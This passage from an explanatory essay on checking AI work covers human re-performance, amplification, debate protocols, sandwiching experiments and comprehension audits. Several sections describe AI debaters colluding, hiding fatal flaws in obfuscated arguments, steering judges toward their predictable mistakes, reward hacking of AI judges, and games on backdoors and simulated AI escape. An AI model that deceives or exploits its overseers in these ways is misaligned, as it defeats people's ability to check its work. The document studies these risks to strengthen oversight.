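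A randomised experiment on programmers gives clearer evidence about people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. The experiment covered one short session and didn't test whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. But if trainees learn less, an organisation will have fewer people who can reproduce AI work when its present experts retire.

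Some people who can still do the work without AI no longer want to. METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% in early 2025, and it began a larger trial that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that some participants did not submit the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. The remaining people and tasks were unrepresentative, and METR concluded that the results probably understated how much AI helped.

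Unlike METR, which relied on volunteers, employers can require people to redo work, but they still need to pay for the practice and check that it works. For example, the insurer could have trainee assessors decide claims without AI for their first year. If reproducers start to make more errors on test claims, the insurer should retrain them before attributing the extra disagreements to the AI.

### Reproducing only a part

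When a whole task takes too long to redo, people may still be able to redo some of its steps. Suppose a 32-hour task divides into 20 steps of 96 minutes. Redoing 300 randomly chosen steps takes 480 hours, compared with 9,600 hours for 300 whole tasks. If all 300 steps are correct, the error rate per step is probably below 1%.

That gives less assurance about the whole task than it seems to. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, about 18% of tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰) contain at least one error. Reproducers who start from the AI's earlier work might also carry out the fifth step perfectly even though the plan went wrong at the second.

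Some long tasks don't divide into separate steps. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Anyone who redoes one repair first has to learn that history, which may take most of the time the organisation hoped to save.

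The best steps to re-perform are therefore those with a clear starting point and a large effect on the result. In a year-long engineering project, these might be calculating the maximum load and choosing the material.

| Choice | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce in full | The starting materials still exist, tested people can do the task, and the result will arrive in time | A decision to pay or refuse a claim |
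| Reproduce a part | The whole task is too long or can't be repeated, but an important step can be redone from original records | The load calculation in a bridge design, or the next offer in a negotiation |
| Use another check | No important step can be redone, or no available person is accurate enough | A computer check of a proof, a repeat of the key experiment, or a comparison of average outcomes |

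## Moving from full reproduction to debate and other assisted checks

People could judge much of the AI work that is impractical for them to redo, if they had enough time. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the shortage of human time is the main reason to develop scalable oversight, ahead of AI actions that nobody could understand however hard they tried. Bodkin and colleagues also put the shortage of time first. Better methods would let people reach equally good judgements in fewer hours.

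The time an organisation allows for each judgement limits how subtle a fault it can catch. If an engineer needs ten hours to find a security hole in an AI-written program and the company allows one, the hole will probably get through. Developers could spend more time on each judgement if powerful models learned a lot from each example, because they would then need fewer judgements. Shlegeris considers this an important open question. Delay also matters, because an AI agent that waits two days for approval is much less useful.

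### Splitting a task with amplification

Amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, saves time by having a person do only the top level of a task. The person splits a hard question into smaller ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the assistants to give the combined answer directly, so they can help with harder questions in the next round.

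An assessor at the insurer might ask an assistant when a leak began, which version of the policy applied, and whether anything in the file contradicts the plumber's report. If the answers are good, the decision might take 10 minutes instead of 90. But the assessor saves that time by not reading the file, so if the assistant overlooks a later letter from the plumber, the assessor will too.

For a long task, the assistants have to be extremely reliable. Suppose an engineering firm's AI concludes that a bridge design is safe. The conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for four levels, which makes 10,000 claims at the bottom. The conclusion holds only if all of them are true. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 1,670 hours.

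To be 90% sure that all 10,000 answers are right, the firm needs assistants that get no more than about one basic claim in 100,000 wrong. By the earlier formula for a sample with no errors, confirming that rate would take about 300,000 correct reproductions, or 50,000 hours. Amplification reduces the work of answering one large question, but the firm still has to check whether the small answers are reliable.

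### Letting an opponent choose the sample

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's work. The two systems take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning, so a system that spots a flaw in the other's case has a reason to point it out.

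Suppose one of the bridge's 10,000 basic claims is false and the opponent knows which. The opponent tells the judge which of the ten main claims is wrong. The first AI defends that claim with the ten claims beneath it, and the opponent picks one of those. After four choices in all, the judge has a single basic claim to check. The table is based on ten minutes for reading the claims at each level, ten minutes for the final check, and the assumption that anyone who checks the false claim recognises that it is false.

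| Method | Basic claims a person checks | Human time | Chance of finding the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo everything | 10,000 | 1,670 hours | 100% |
| Redo a random sample | 300 | 50 hours | 3% |
| Debate | 1 | 50 minutes | 100% |

A fifth level would raise the number of basic claims to 100,000. The random sample's chance of finding the false one would fall to 0.3%, while the debate would take ten minutes longer. The judge in a debate still checks only a tiny sample, but the opponent chooses it, so the rarity of the error no longer matters.

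*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a long program and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second objects to a step that relies on a library of shared code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

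Debate could also help with omissions, which reviewers find hard to notice. An opponent that has read the whole insurance file can quote the plumber's later letter, and the assessor can then check the letter's date.

### What the opponent and the judge must be able to do

The opponent has to try to expose the flaw. Training is supposed to ensure this, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge instead. They may also share a blind spot, particularly if they are copies of one model, and then neither will mention the late letter. Some researchers are looking for methods that need no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), for example, studies protocols in which a single AI system proves its result to the checker.

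The judge has to be able to decide the final claim, but *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that sophisticated arguments may depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. A debate also follows one line of evidence, whereas many judgements require weighing several together. The opponent can challenge a summary of all the evidence, but the paper leaves open whether this would give the right result when the considerations combine in complicated ways.

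A dishonest opponent can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose the bridge is safe and all 10,000 claims are true, but the judge would wrongly reject 100 of them. A judge who checked one claim at random would make that mistake 1% of the time. An opponent that can identify those 100 claims can steer every debate to one of them and win each time. Letting an opponent choose which claim is checked therefore makes a competent judge much more effective, but it also makes a judge whose mistakes are predictable much easier to fool.

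### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, using physics questions among others. They found that dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, so an opponent might know the argument was wrong without knowing where.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

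Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. In their physics debates, though, they saw no obvious way to distinguish the dishonest arguments from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on many steps. An honest opponent can say only that there is probably an error somewhere, which a dishonest opponent can also say about a sound argument.

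If the opponent in the bridge example cannot locate the false claim, it can only guess. Debate then works no better than random sampling, and the judge will find the flaw in one debate out of 10,000. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people could then trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws.

### How much human judgement debate needs

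*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses obfuscation by having one AI write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. An opposing AI points to one step, and a person checks only that step. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the amount of human judgement needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The honest AI also needs little more computation than it would need to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

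The proof also covers questions people disagree on. For example, an AI reviewing research on caffeine and learning might exclude a study and estimate that 75% of people would call it clearly flawed. If the opponent disputes the estimate, the researchers ask a group of people about that study and compare their answers with the 75% figure.

The number of judgements then grows in proportion to K², where K measures how far a small change in people's judgements could shift the final answer. This number can be very large even though it doesn't depend on the argument's length. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The researchers also proved the result in Lean, with different constants.

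*Debate is efficient with your time* asks how much of a debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that for a calculation made of *s* simple logical steps:

bits the judge must read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a calculation of about a million steps (2²⁰), the judge reads at most 23 bits. Twenty bits identify the disputed step, one gives its claimed result, and two give its inputs. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake.

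*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach a result by a short route even when an argument a person could check would be far too long to write out. Debaters could then explore only part of that argument, and a dishonest one could again hide a flaw in the rest.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by changing the opponent's job. One AI, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and defends that claim with further claims. At the end, a person judges a basic claim. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the right direction.

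Suppose the bridge argument contains one false claim and neither AI knows where. The estimator can give each of the ten main claims a 10% chance of being false. If the prover picks one at random, it is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. At the next level the error is one point, and at the bottom it is 0.01 points. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, and the estimator can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw.

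However, an honest prover can lose if its argument is fragile. The protocol requires that if each smaller claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. For example, a drug may seem effective because two-thirds of studies support it. Even if a sixth of all the studies proved worthless, at least half would still support it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a ρ of 4 for this example.

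In the bridge argument, one false claim out of ten is enough to overturn the claim above it, so ρ is 10, the maximum for ten claims. We can expect large savings from the protocol only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims at each split. To get them, an engineer would have to restructure the argument, perhaps by adding independent tests, so that no single claim could overturn it. The estimator's allowed workload also grows more than eightfold with each extra claim in a split, so the prover can divide its argument into only a few parts at a time.

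The first version of the theory had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version.

### Testing assisted checks against experts' answers

Researchers can test such methods by sandwiching, which uses an AI system more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. Non-experts answer questions with the AI's help but without the experts', and the researchers score their answers against the experts' answers. If a method helps non-experts reach the experts' answers, it may also help experts supervise an AI more capable than they are.

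Human re-performance thus provides the answer key for testing assisted checks. The insurer could have experienced assessors decide 300 claims blind, then use their decisions to score trainees who work with an AI assistant, trainees who watch a debate, and trainees who do neither. The insurer would need the 450 hours of expert work only once, however many methods it compared.

In an early test in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had participants chat with an unreliable language model and then answer multiple-choice questions. Some questions were on academic and professional subjects, and others were about a long story that participants had only five minutes to consult. The participants did better than either the model or people working alone.

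Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the data and doubt that participants were catching the model's mistakes. On the academic questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, which would explain some of the difference. But the pattern also fits participants answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer otherwise.

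That strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 55%. The model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person defers to the model whenever they don't know the answer, they score 82% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7), which is higher than either would score alone, but they catch none of the model's errors on the questions they couldn't answer.

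In a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers in Britain judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants saw each answer, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, which came to about 16 hours per person. The half who also received research suggestions from GPT-4 were 73% accurate, and the other half were 74% accurate. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer.

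Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching the questions, even when the answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. GPT-4 is an old model. The experiment also had no group that researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, so it doesn't show how much blinding would have helped.

Sandwiching becomes unreliable as the experts' own mistakes start to matter. If the assessors who write the insurer's answer key err on 5% of claims, a method that always gives the right answer will score only 95%. If no expert can do the task, there is no answer key, and researchers may have to assume that a method that worked on easier tasks also works on this one.

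### Debates with human judges

In most early experiments, researchers created a gap in knowledge by letting the debaters read a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports one such experiment. Judges were right 84% of the time after two people debated the question, and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer that may be wrong. When AI systems took the speaking roles, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, so debate showed no advantage.

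In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general subject.

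| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate produced a statistically significant improvement, but the final accuracy was less than eight percentage points above chance. Weighted voting did better, and a group of judges may be harder to exploit than a single judge. Having the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so an organisation could send cases with less confident judgments for fuller reproduction.

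Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more encouraging results on claims about COVID-19. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges instructed to imitate particular people reached 78.5%.

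Debate can also provide a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues say they provide the first evidence that training with debate makes AI systems less likely to exploit flaws in how an AI judge scores them. They also cite other work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge while their accuracy on mathematics improved.

### How oversight changes as the gap in ability grows

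Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They used AI models in both roles and rated their abilities on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for every one it loses.

The models played four games. In debate, the overseer judged which side was right. In the other three, it had to identify a hidden enemy among the players, detect a backdoor in a program, or stop a simulated AI from escaping. The researchers then calculated how likely oversight was to succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, allowing a chain in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one.

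| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden enemy (Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate had by far the highest success rate, but the games are not directly comparable because a debate judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better on most question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Even so, all four success rates fell further as the gap widened. The games were also simplified. For example, the backdoors had to deceive an AI reviewer and were often obvious to people.

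### Sharing the work between people and AI

The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested a less ambitious way to save human time, sending people only the cases an AI system was unsure about. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate, and the researchers compared its verdicts with high-quality human ratings. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of its repeated attempts that reached the same verdict.

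| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people voting on the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so people could improve the overall result even though they were worse than the AI on average. But going by the figures, the AI made about 125 mistakes among the 1,638 sentences that no person saw, about three-quarters of all the errors left in the best arrangement. Random checks of the confident answers are therefore still necessary.

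The kind of help mattered in a separate comparison of individual raters. They got 69.3% of the uncertain sentences right without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy further when the AI was right, but lowered it below that of unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing them two AI explanations with opposite verdicts, a very short form of debate, did not help. These results support the earlier advice to let reproducers use tools that find evidence but not tools that suggest a decision, although even selected quotations can leave something out.

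The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, the accuracy of raters working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across the full set, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy. An organisation that adopts an assistant because it helped new staff should test it again once those staff are experienced.

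In an online discussion of the work, a commenter objected that if an AI can predict what a human committee would decide, the committee doesn't need to meet. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that checking whether the predictions were accurate would still require human input. Counterfactual oversight also requires human input, because it depends on a person actually deciding a few of the cases.

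### AI-assisted reproduction of published research

AI can also help people redo a task in full. Brodeur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and looked for errors in the papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and others let it lead with minimal guidance.

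Teams with an AI assistant reproduced results about as often as human-only teams, while AI-led teams had a success rate 57 percentage points lower than human-only teams. But human-only teams found an average of 0.7 more major errors per team than assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams. The teams used AI models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would lead the work. The gap in error detection between human-only and assisted teams is a more lasting concern, because an assistant can help people reach the published number without making them better at noticing that the analysis behind it is wrong.

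### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed the comprehension audit, a check for AI laboratories that does not involve redoing the work. Independent experts choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it. The experts try to find out whether those people understood the work when they approved it, however much of it an AI system did.

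The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last 90 minutes. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves, and why they made the main decisions. They need only be familiar with the results and their analysis, and they don't have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can. The auditors give little notice of the meeting, so that nobody has time to learn the work beforehand.

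If the team fails, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues want no disciplinary action against individuals, since people who fear punishment would have more reason to hide what they don't know. They also hope the prospect of an audit will make researchers check AI output more carefully.

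The audits rely on sampling, and the numbers are small because the proposal is aimed at a common fault.

| Share of work its team does not understand | Random audits for a 90% chance of finding a case | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

If researchers across a laboratory are losing track of what their AI systems do, 17 audits a quarter could reveal it. To find rarer failures, the auditors would have to look for warning signs, such as large changes that no person commented on.

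A team can pass and still be wrong, because its members may understand exactly how they ran an experiment but misread its results. But a team that fails cannot credibly vouch for the work, and probably couldn't reproduce it either.

The auditors need expert knowledge too. They may use AI to prepare, but they have to understand the work well enough to question its creators and defend the grade they give. A single piece of research may include hundreds of AI agent runs, so preparing for each audit could take longer as the laboratory's AI systems do more, even if the laboratory keeps the number of audits fixed.
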